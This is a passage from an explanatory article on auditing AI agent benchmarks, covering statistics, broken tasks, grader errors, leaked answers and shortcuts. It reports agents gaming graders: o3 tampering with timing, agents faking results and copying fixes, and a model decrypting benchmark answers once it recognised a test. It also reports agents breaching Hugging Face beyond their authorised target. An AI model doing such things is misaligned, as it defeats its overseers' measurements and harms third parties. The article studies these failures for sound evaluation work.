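The first row is fairly good evidence that the first agent is better, while the result in the second row could easily be due to chance. The totals of 22 and 14 are close to the launch results of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so those scores alone don't show which model was ahead. Stanford's AIMS Lab has published task-by-task results for eight systems on *OSWorld 2.0*, which makes paired comparisons possible.

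Pairing works best when combined with repeated attempts. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison of single runs can distinguish two typical models only if their scores differ by at least 11 points. Pairing and averaging over repeated attempts reduces the required difference to two to four points.

Leaderboards compare many agents at once, which makes it more likely that some will appear different by chance. Six agents form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one pair looked different at the usual 5% threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore recommends correcting for multiple comparisons as well as pairing.

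### Two agents that both average 80%

An average score can't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. Over many attempts at ten tasks, an agent that always solves the same eight and never the other two averages 80%, and so does an agent that solves each task on about four of every five attempts.

| Agent | Success rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same eight tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
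| Solves every task four times in five | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |

The 41% is 0.8 multiplied by itself four times. Doing the same to the first agent's average would be wrong, so testers have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average over tasks. Yao and colleagues give these estimates for a task with c successes in n attempts, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

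pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

The invoice agent succeeded in six of eight attempts. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight, and 20 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/56, or 36%. Only two attempts failed, so every choice of three includes at least one success, and pass@3 is 100%. Cubing the observed 75% success rate would give a pass^3 of 42%, but that shortcut overestimates pass^k on average when the success rate comes from few attempts.

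Real agents lie between the two in the table. In one configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the model DeepSWE-preview had a success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^5 would have been 0.5%.

Pass@k suits work that needs only one good attempt, if someone can recognise it and the failed attempts do no harm. Pass^k suits agents that act unattended. The plain success rate is enough to estimate how much of a workload an agent will complete in one pass. Even for that purpose, the first agent in the table has a practical advantage, because its owner can learn which two tasks to give to a person.

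### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured several kinds of reliability separately. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA's 165 public questions and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. Each model attempted each task five times.

- Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, averaged over tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, and four successes in five score 0.36.
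- Calibration measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy. After each task, the researchers asked the agent for a confidence score from 0 to 100.
- Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5.
- Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by ordinary accuracy. The alterations were tool errors, changed data formats and reworded instructions.

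On Princeton HAL's reliability page, agents' outcome consistency on GAIA ranges from 0.58 to 0.84 and their calibration from 0.38 to 0.97. Nearly all the agents handled tool errors and new formats well, but the worst-affected agent lost about a third of its accuracy when the question was reworded. The most accurate agent, at 79.2%, had the lowest discrimination, 0.57, so its confidence scores would be of little help in deciding which answers to check.

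Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy, with moderate gains on tau-bench and barely any on GAIA. Calibration clearly improved in recent models, but consistency improved little, and discrimination on GAIA didn't improve noticeably.

This conclusion depends partly on how they define reliability, which they deliberately separate from accuracy, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. On GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate one both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. The overall score also includes robustness to tool errors and format changes, which was already near its maximum for most models.

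Pass^k, however, is much higher for the most accurate agent. Its accuracy and consistency imply that it answered at least 58% of the questions correctly in all five runs, while the least accurate agent can't have done so on more than 12.9%. Someone who needs the same task done correctly every time is therefore much better off with the more accurate agent. The Princeton measures are more useful for choosing between agents of similar accuracy and for checking whether an agent can tell when it has failed.

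### How researchers make a human baseline

A human baseline is also a test result, and it depends on who took the test and under what conditions. WebArena reports a 78% success rate for computer science students on 170 of its tasks, while OSWorld reports about 88% for another group of computer science students on 100 WebArena tasks. Both samples were small, so some of this difference may be chance.

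Researchers have to make several choices:

- They can recruit ordinary users, students or specialists. A baseline from people who have never used a program is lower than one from people who use it daily.
- A flat fee per task rewards speed, while a bonus for correct work rewards care.
- A short time limit turns slow successes into failures. A fair test also gives people the same instructions, files and internet access as the agent.
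- People sometimes give up, and researchers can count those attempts as failures or leave them out.

How researchers treat failures can change a baseline a lot. Suppose 70 of 100 people finish a task in an average of 60 minutes and the other 30 give up after two hours. Dropping the people who gave up raises the success rate from 70% to 100% and lowers the average time from 78 minutes to 60. Even 78 minutes understates how long the task takes, because the 30 had not finished when they stopped. Estimates of time horizons face the same problem.

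Published reports often leave out these details. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. General agent benchmarks would benefit from the same rules.

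### What "above human" means on OSWorld

OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 had surpassed human performance on OSWorld-Verified, scoring 75.0% against 72.4% for humans. The human figure comes from computer science students with basic software skills who hadn't seen the tasks or used the programs before.

The margin of error on this 2.6-point gap is more than six points, even before allowing for differences between the tests. Xie and colleagues also repaired tasks and published new agent results when they released OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, but kept the human score from the original version. Some of the students may have lost points because of faults that were fixed before GPT-5.4 was tested.

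The first objection no longer applies to the best agents. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that they exceeded 85% by July 2026, a lead of more than 12 points. It's reasonable to conclude that a leading agent succeeds more often on OSWorld's short tasks than a computer-literate person who is new to the program. Such an agent is useful to someone who needs one chart from an unfamiliar spreadsheet program.

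The comparison doesn't show that agents are better than experienced users, or that they can do everything the students could. An agent could score 85% and still fail tasks that every student found easy. The success rate also doesn't measure effort. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that even the best of 16 agents needed significantly more steps than people did.

The lead on short tasks also does not carry over to longer work, as shown by the 20.6% score on OSWorld 2.0. An office manager deciding whether to replace an experienced bookkeeper would need a different baseline, measured on bookkeepers doing the same repaired tasks in the software they use every day.

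## Finding broken tasks and wrong grades

A margin of error accounts for luck, but not for a task that nobody could complete or a grader that rejects correct work. An auditor can find such faults by checking each task for two properties, which *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if the agent has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes every attempt that completed the task and no others. Either property can fail in two directions, and the four examples below all come from real benchmarks.

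| | Makes scores too high | Makes scores too low |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty task | An agent can pass by doing nothing | The task asks for the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery |
| Faulty grader | It treats an attack command that never ran as a successful attack | It rejects "$5.00" because the answer key has "$5" |

An auditor can look for most of these faults without testing a single model. For the invoice task, the checks might be:

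1. Run a reference solution, which is a set of actions known to be correct. If it fails, either the task or the grader is broken.
2. Run an agent that does nothing. If it passes, the starting state already satisfies the grader.
3. Submit correct but unusual work, such as an email that says "a dozen chairs" instead of "12 chairs". It should pass.
4. Submit work with one mistake, such as a message to the wrong supplier. It should fail.

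Once some agents have attempted the task, the auditor can also read the surprising attempts, such as a strong agent's failure on a task that weak agents pass.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned checks like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items in three parts. They first studied 17 benchmarks that leading AI developers use or that had won awards.

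The items on tasks require, for example, that the environment clears anything left from the previous run, that the agent can't reach the answers, and that nothing in the environment changes after release. The items on graders depend on the grading method. A program that searches for a phrase should account for the word "not" and should fail an agent that lists every possible answer. A program that compares final states should accept every correct outcome and also check what the agent should have left unchanged. The third part covers reporting, including whether the makers disclose known faults and how much those faults affect the scores.

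The team applied the list to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faulty tasks, seven had faulty graders, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

In tau-bench, the customer-service test, the agent should refuse and change nothing in 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that returns only empty responses therefore passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks, or 38%, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on GPT-4o.

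Zhu and colleagues describe this as overestimating performance by 38%, but 38% is the most an agent could gain by doing nothing. A real agent can lose points on the same tasks by giving in to the customer, so the tasks do test something. Low scores are hard to interpret, though, because a reader who sees 35% can't tell whether the agent knows any of the airline's rules. The grader could require the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer which rule forbids the change.

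Other faults lowered scores. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had stopped working because real websites had changed, which lowered the agent UI-TARS's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points. A repaired version of OSWorld came out in July 2025, the same month as the checklist. WebArena, by contrast, overstated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary from the team behind the checklist, mentions that WebArena's model judge accepted 45 + 8 as 63.

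Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers what it contains from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log but didn't check that the database had executed it, which inflated scores by 32.5 points. In another type, agents passed so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug. They found that agents could contact a server directly, although the task was supposed to require them to make the target website contact it.

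### Rechecking 150 failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each reviewed every attempt, including the screenshots, and decided whether the agent had really failed. Two groups of people then independently judged 104 of the attempts, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or its cause.

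| Benchmark | Failures checked | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

In 10.7% of cases, the agent completed the task but the grader rejected its work. For example, a WebArena agent correctly listed the five posts among a forum's top ten that recommended a single book. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. These cases included OSWorld's impossible battery question and an AssistantBench task in which an agent looking for somewhere to eat ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. In a further 3.3%, there was too little evidence to judge.

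The overall rate has a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%, and the figures for single benchmarks are much less certain. WorkArena's zero out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of more than 10%. The result also depends on the judge. People reviewed 104 attempts, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge, and the share of wrong verdicts in this group ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% across the four sets of labels. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 grader errors instead of 14 and Claude found 6 instead of 10, so an auditor with only a text log will miss many grader errors.

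The study is good evidence that graders often reject correct work. But it included no attempts that the benchmarks had marked as successes, so it can't show whether scores are too low overall. Undeserved passes could cancel out the undeserved failures, and the CVE-Bench result shows that such passes can also be common.

### What wrong verdicts do to a high score

Suppose an agent scores 80% and 15.3% of its failures are invalid. Grader errors account for 2.1 of its 20 percentage points of failure, and broken tasks account for 0.9. Counting the grader errors as successes and excluding the broken tasks raises its score to (80 + 2.1) ÷ (100 − 0.9), or about 83%. This correction of about three points is as large as many of the gaps between leading models.

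The share of failures that are wrongly graded changes as agents improve. If 5 of a benchmark's 100 tasks fail every attempt, even correct ones, those 5 make up a larger share of an agent's failures as it solves more of the other 95.

| Agent's score | All failures | Failures on the faulty tasks | Share of failures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 5 | 8% |
| 80% | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
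| 95% | 5 | 5 | 100% |

Three points may be too small a correction for the best current agents, because a better agent has fewer failures of its own but still faces the same faulty tasks. Most of the audited attempts came from a collection published in 2025, whose agents probably had many more failures of their own.

Some grader errors affect only agents that solve a task in an unusual way. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that stronger models find valid solutions that the test's author didn't expect. These errors could therefore become more common as models improve.

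SWE-bench Verified is an example of faults concentrating among the tasks that models still fail. Professional developers had screened its tasks before its release in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had faulty tests, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. If the other tasks were sound, a developer who read only the often-failed tasks would have found faults more than three times as often as one who picked tasks at random.

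### Expert review

Experts in the field can judge whether the instructions make sense and whether the grader would accept the same answers as a professional. But careful review before release doesn't catch every fault. According to *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 received an average of three hours of human review each, and the makers also had an agent try to cheat on every task. Buchanan and colleagues still found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks.

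In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One task asked the agent to speed up a database query, but the tests required the database file to stay identical down to the last byte, which the instructions didn't mention. Eight tasks had problems with their computing environment, such as too little memory or time. In 12, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since its release. Some tasks had more than one fault. No review before release could have found those 12 changes, but rerunning the reference solution at regular intervals can, and it takes almost no human time.

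### Statistical flagging

A statistical check needs only a table of which models passed which tasks. It assumes the benchmark measures one main ability, so models with higher overall scores should be more likely to pass any given task. If strong models fail a task that weak ones pass, the task may be broken or wrongly graded.

Suppose six agents have overall scores of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The four lowest-scoring agents pass the invoice task and the top two fail. The correlation between passing this task and the overall score is −0.83, but it should be positive. An auditor who read the two failed answers might find that both agents had written "a dozen chairs".

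*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, a paper from Stanford, combines this measure with two others, which compare each question with the other questions instead of with the total. It tests the method on nine sets of questions, on subjects including mathematics and medicine. Up to 84% of the flagged questions had evident flaws. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) gives 84% as the result across all nine sets, but the paper presents it as the best case. The "$5" example also comes from this project. The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions. A language model can then do a first review of the flagged questions and explain to an expert why they may be flawed.

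None of the nine was an agent benchmark, and the method will probably work less well on agent benchmarks. They often have a hundred tasks or fewer and results for only one or two dozen agents, so odd patterns can arise by chance. They also mix different skills, and a sound task that requires an uncommon skill may correlate negatively with the rest. The method can't detect a broken task that every agent fails, because a correlation requires variation in scores. An auditor would need the reference solution to find such a fault.

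### Review by AI models

A language model can read a task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests in minutes. *Every Benchmark is Broken* used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well the tests in Terminal-Bench 2.0 covered each task. Claude gave 15 tasks a low rating. The author judged two of these to be false alarms and didn't feel qualified to assess three others. Claude gave its lowest rating to a task about recovering lost changes to a website. The finished files were already in a folder the agent could see, and the tests didn't check whether the agent had recovered anything.

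Buchanan and colleagues built a fuller procedure. One agent gathers evidence, including past attempts and users' complaints. A second looks for faults and proposes repairs, and a third challenges its conclusions and runs the reference solution. People decide what to change. The agents had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4% against the final list of 28 repaired tasks. This implies that they flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 needed repair, and missed eight that did. These figures may overstate the agents' accuracy, since their own reports helped to produce the list.

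A later test avoided that problem in part, because people checked all 34 tasks in a sample from another benchmark, whether or not the agents had flagged them. The agents flagged 14 tasks, and people confirmed 12 of them. The agents missed some faults that take subject knowledge to notice, including a wrong answer in a biology test and a question with two plausible answers. AI review is already good enough to decide where experts should look first, but a benchmark that passes it may still have faults.

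### Why unit tests didn't protect SWE-Bench Pro

Coding benchmarks can have these problems too, even though they grade programs by running tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each one several times, running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither group looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher. A separate audit, which its author describes in a comment on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, covered the whole set and found 15% to 24% of the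 tasks unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", because OpenAI also counts tasks that are too easy to pass as broken.

OpenAI found four main faults. Some tests require details that the instructions don't give, and some instructions leave out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. A few instructions lead the agent towards the wrong behaviour. These faults come from how the benchmark's makers collect tasks. Developers write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the agent never sees. A test can check that change well and still reject a different solution that works just as well.

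The best models' score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones account for at most 70 points of that score, so at least ten points came from broken tasks. Agents may have passed some of these with incomplete fixes and others by guessing what the tests required or remembering the original code. The 80.3% could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of programming ability. In the same article, OpenAI withdrew its February recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

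### Epoch AI's Benchmark Reviews

Most people who use a benchmark can't audit it themselves. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart describes in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. It gives each benchmark one of three grades: verified, flawed, or not enough information. In the batch that Mantell and Stewart announced on 23 October, one benchmark was verified, three were flawed, and four came with too little information for a verdict.

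The third grade is useful because it stops people from assuming that a secret test is sound. Makers have a good reason to keep tests secret, since this helps avoid contamination. *Every Benchmark is Broken* suggests that they publish some of the tasks for inspection and keep the rest private.

A single grade doesn't show a buyer how much a fault matters, though. In an earlier, more informative review of OSWorld, Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors. It also warned that many instructions were ambiguous and that updates made scores from different dates hard to compare. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants leaderboards to publish this kind of detail themselves, including the hidden requirements in their tests and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

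### What repair costs

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the version with the 28 repaired tasks, and on the version before the repairs. Scores changed by up to 12 points and agents moved by up to three places, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.958. Much of the change came from five tasks, which agents passed at most 15% of the time before the repairs and more than half the time after. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repairs. They gained little because most of the repaired tasks were hard, and some repairs made the tests stricter.

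The old version could therefore separate strong agents from weak ones, but it wasn't reliable enough to choose between two near the top. It was also a poor measure of how much of the work an agent could do.

Every repair also means that new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. *Every Benchmark is Broken* calls for frequent updates. A reader who works on benchmarks professionally objected that rerunning old models is slow, that some are no longer available, and that the point of a benchmark is to be a fixed set of tasks. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to measure progress over several years.

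Maintainers can't reliably convert scores from the old version of a benchmark to the new one. On average, the new Terminal-Bench score is 2.1 points plus 1.04 times the old one, so an old score of 60% corresponds to 64.5%. But Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than seven points above its predicted value, an error larger than most of the differences people want to measure.

Dropping the faulty tasks takes less work than repairing them, and it lets maintainers recalculate old scores from the remaining tasks. For Terminal-Bench, dropping them would have left 61 tasks, but 19 of the 28 faulty ones were hard, so the benchmark would have become easier just as agents were getting better.

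Maintainers could save work by releasing small numbered versions that only fix faults. Testers would then rerun just the changed tasks, 28 out of 89 in this case, and could still compare old and new models on the other 61. This works only if they have published results for each task and kept the harness and settings the same. Terminal-Bench 3.0's maintainers promise regular updates of this kind, although they will also add tasks. Before accepting a task, they have experts review it and run a leading agent, the reference solution and an agent that tries to cheat.

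## Detecting leaked answers and shortcuts

An agent can score well without the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, even if its tasks are sound. The invoice task shows four ways this can happen.

| Cause | What it would look like in the invoice task | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the training data | The model remembers that the furniture firm billed for too many chairs | New or private tasks |
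| Answers found during the test | The agent finds the task's answer key on a public website | Searching the logs, blocking websites |
| Training aimed at the benchmark's format | The model has practised on thousands of invoice tasks with one planted mistake each | Variants that break the pattern |
| Grader exploitation | The agent changes the file that tells the grader whether the sheet is correct | A grader the agent can't reach |

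### Answers in the training data

Developers train models on much of the public web, so a benchmark that anyone can download may end up in later models' training data. Coding benchmarks are especially vulnerable. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, so the correct fixes were online before the benchmark existed. According to the news digest *LLMs battle in RTS code & Benchmarks* (2026), OpenAI stopped trusting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, citing training contamination and faulty tests.

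Agent tasks offer some protection against leaked answers because the agent still has to act. A model that remembers that the chairs were overbilled must still fill in the sheet and write to the supplier, but it can skip the hard part of comparing the documents.

Suppose an agent can solve a share p of the tasks unaided, and also knows the answers to a random share f. Its score is then

score = p + f × (1 − p)

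If 20% of the answers have leaked, an agent that would otherwise score 40% scores 52%, and one that would otherwise score 80% scores 84%. Leakage therefore raises the weaker agent's score more and makes the gap between the two look smaller, at least if both have seen the same answers.

The most direct check for leaked answers is to test models on newly written tasks. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Because the models might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version using flaws from the previous three months. Chen tested models on the sequel to *Slay the Spire* for the same reason.

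Agents may score lower on new tasks because those tasks are harder, so a lower score doesn't prove that answers to the old tasks leaked. Testers can check whether the new tasks are harder by having people attempt both sets, as LiveBrowseComp did.

Testers can also change details of an existing task. For example, they can edit a furniture invoice that overbills for chairs so that it overbills for lamps instead. If the agent still writes to the supplier about chairs, it is working from memory. This check takes little work, but it won't catch a model that has memorised the method instead of the answer.

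### Answers found during the test

An agent with web access may look up the benchmark instead of doing the task. Kapoor and colleagues found eight such cases in AssistantBench, where agents got the correct answer from a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face or from a research paper. They found these cases by having a language model search 1,634 attempt logs from three benchmarks for shortcuts, broken instructions and other behaviour. People then checked a sample of the flagged attempts. This check shows how many of the flags were right, but not how many shortcuts the model missed.

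Eight cases is probably less than one per agent, so looking up answers can't have raised most scores by much. The logs contained other shortcuts. Some agents did better on AssistantBench by guessing from common patterns than by searching. On two scientific benchmarks, CORE-Bench and SciCode, agents sometimes wrote plausible results directly into their programs so that the tests would pass.

The official tau-bench code includes an agent whose prompt contains worked examples, some of them real test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this leak only after paying for the runs, and they dropped that agent from their analysis.

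The logs also revealed problems other than shortcuts. In about 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. In some flight-booking tasks, agents paid with the wrong credit card. Success rates don't distinguish between kinds of failure, because an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a customer's card number both score zero.

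Answers can also be on the machine where the agent works. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had obtained roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fixes from the project's history. Counting those answers as failures lowers its score to about 61%. It might have solved some of those tasks without copying, so the score it deserves lies between the two figures.

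Testers can delete such histories and block websites known to host the answers. Blocking is less reliable because copies turn up in new places, and it may also block other pages on the same site that a research task needs. For tasks that don't need the live web, cutting off internet access is simpler.

### Training for the format

Developers can raise a score without any leaked answers by training the model on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark's. *Every Benchmark is Broken* points out that the environments developers train agents in are already much like benchmarks. In Berseth's grid games, this kind of training was enough for a small model to outscore much more capable ones.

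Such training isn't cheating in itself, since a model that has practised on thousands of spreadsheets may really be better at spreadsheets. But the score misleads readers who expect the improvement to carry over to work the model hasn't practised. For example, if every practice task had exactly one faulty invoice, the agent might learn to stop after finding one. Variants with two faulty invoices or none would reveal the habit.

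Training is the hardest cause of inflated scores to prove, because outsiders seldom know what a developer trained on. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes choosing the obscure game *Earthborne Rangers* partly so that models wouldn't know it from training. It adds that focused training could plausibly raise scores, but developers probably haven't tried it. That protection may weaken as the benchmark becomes better known.

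Developers can also tune the software around the model. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the tables that four companies published with their new models within one week. A company may search for the best settings for its own model and then list older or third-party scores for its competitors. For Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% and Meta reported 50.3%. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the test set-up rather than from training.

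### Passing without doing the task

Grader exploitation, often called reward hacking, means getting a high score by satisfying the grader without completing the task. It differs from an ordinary grader error, in which the grader wrongly scores a legitimate attempt.

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for such weaknesses. The agent works out how a benchmark calculates its scores, lists the flaws, and writes a program that collects as many points as possible without solving any tasks. The program must start the benchmark normally and use only the information and actions available to an agent under test.

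In May 2026, the researchers reported near-perfect scores on nine of ten well-known benchmarks, including OSWorld, WebArena, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. The exception was AgentBench, whose environments differ so much that no single exploit worked in all of them. The tool found 219 flaws in total, but a few basic ones made most of the exploits possible. In some benchmarks the agent and the grader ran on the same computer, and in others the grader trusted output that the agent could alter. In WebArena, the agent could access the answers.

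This doesn't mean published scores on these benchmarks are false, because Wang and colleagues told their tool to cheat, whereas a normal agent is trying to finish a task. But there is good evidence that agents also cheat unprompted. *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes how OpenAI's o3, asked to make a program faster, instead tampered with how the scorer measured time. On GSO, a benchmark for speeding up software, more than half of o3's apparent solutions were reward hacks.

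*BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often agents take shortcuts by planting them in machine-learning tasks. Seven leading agents took the shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, and often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The paper calls the 57.1% figure a lower bound on how often agents take shortcuts when they can. That seems too strong, since shortcuts in real benchmarks may be harder to notice than planted ones.

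In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated on a hidden message board and broke into Hugging Face, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports. METR investigated in August and found that the agents' main aim was apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

The safest design copies the agent's finished work to a separate machine and grades it there, so the agent never has access to the answers or the grading program. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that SWE-Lancer stored its tests insecurely, so an agent could overwrite them. Benchmark makers should hide how the grader works but tell the agent what it requires. For example, an agent could unfairly lose points for changing February's rows if it wasn't told to leave them alone.

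Repairing a benchmark after release may not be enough. Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent fix the flaws that BenchJack exploited. The original exploits almost stopped working, but when BenchJack looked for new ones, its success fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. The others had weaknesses in their basic design, such as running the agent and grader together. With up to three rounds of repairs, the share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on the four better-designed benchmarks, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, though a stronger agent might find exploits there that BenchJack missed.

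Testers can also plant shortcuts in an environment to see whether an agent takes them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds shortcuts whose use a program can detect with certainty. This avoids relying on people, who are slow, or on model judges, which can be wrong, but it catches only the planted shortcuts.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, though a model could also score zero because it recognised that it was being tested.

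### How GPT-6 Astra broke a board-game benchmark

A shortcut can also be legal. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has a model play the board game ten times and keeps the better of its last two scores, each out of 21 objectives. Players must travel efficiently and limit fatigue, which uses up their cards and shortens the day. At launch in July 2026, the leading models managed fatigue badly and showed almost no sign of learning from practice.

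GPT-6 Astra then scored far higher than any earlier model, partly by exploiting a card that let it bypass much of this strategy. Other models had used the card, but none had discovered its full potential. The best human player in Epoch AI's tests had used the same approach.

Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September 2026 because it wanted to measure learning in general, not whether a model could find one trick. It also reran several other leading models without the card, and their scores hardly changed, which suggests that older results remain comparable.

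A reasonable argument against the ban is that finding a powerful card through repeated play is a form of learning, and a person who did it would get credit. But once a model has found the card, its score is weak evidence of whether it can plan a journey or manage fatigue. Epoch AI plans to keep testing new models both with and without the card, which is better than choosing one. Its public charts include only the results without it.

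An outside review of the benchmark in July hadn't caught the problem. Generality Labs, an auditing firm hired by Epoch AI, found a software bug and criticised how the set-up tested learning, but found no particular flaws in the game tasks. Some shortcuts become visible only when a model is good enough to use them, so a sudden jump in scores is a good reason to read the logs again.

### When a model recognises a test

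Test awareness, also called evaluation awareness, is a model's recognition that it is being tested. An agent may realise that it is being tested and still complete the task without exploiting the grader. It can also exploit the grader without realising that it is being tested. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) studies agents that come across a weakness in the grading while working on a task, and its instructions never mention a test.

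Test awareness could shift a capability score in either direction. An agent that recognises the invoice task as a test might check every purchase order for a trap, which it wouldn't do in an accounts department. Its score would then be too high. A model could also do worse on purpose to avoid the expected consequences of a high score.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp. On two of them, the model suspected it was being tested, worked out which benchmark it was taking, and found and decrypted the answers. On nine others, it came across leaked answers without looking for them. Even if it would otherwise have failed all eleven questions, they added less than one percentage point to its score, and the two where it identified the benchmark added less than 0.2 points.

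Those figures cover only cases in which the model obtained the answers. They don't show whether it worked harder or more carefully on other questions because it suspected a test, and the size of that effect is still largely unknown. Researchers could measure it by giving agents two equally difficult versions of each task, one with obvious signs of a test and one that looks like ordinary work. Counting how often models mention a test would be easier but less reliable, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

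### What private test sets cost

Keeping tasks private protects against several of these problems. Developers can't train on tasks they have never seen, and agents can't find the answers online. The protection is weaker if testers reach the model through its developer's servers, because the developer then receives the tasks. Keeping tasks private also doesn't stop agents from exploiting an exposed grader.

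When a benchmark is private, outsiders can't check it for broken tasks or wrong answers. Readers have to trust its makers, who may have missed the same kinds of faults that outsiders found in public benchmarks.

Benchmark makers can avoid part of this trade-off by publishing the grading code and a random sample of the tasks, and letting an independent auditor inspect the rest in confidence. The public sample also helps detect leakage. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 public tasks but only 60 of 100 private ones from the same pool. The margin of error on that 20-point gap is about 12 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The agent has probably seen the public tasks, or its developer has practised on them, and the 60% is the better estimate of what it can do.

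## Tracking scores over time and recognising saturation

Leaked answers and shortcuts can distort a single score. Scores over time are also hard to compare because testers often change the tasks, the budget or the scoring between results. The table shows the share of tasks or questions that agents got completely right on five benchmarks. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

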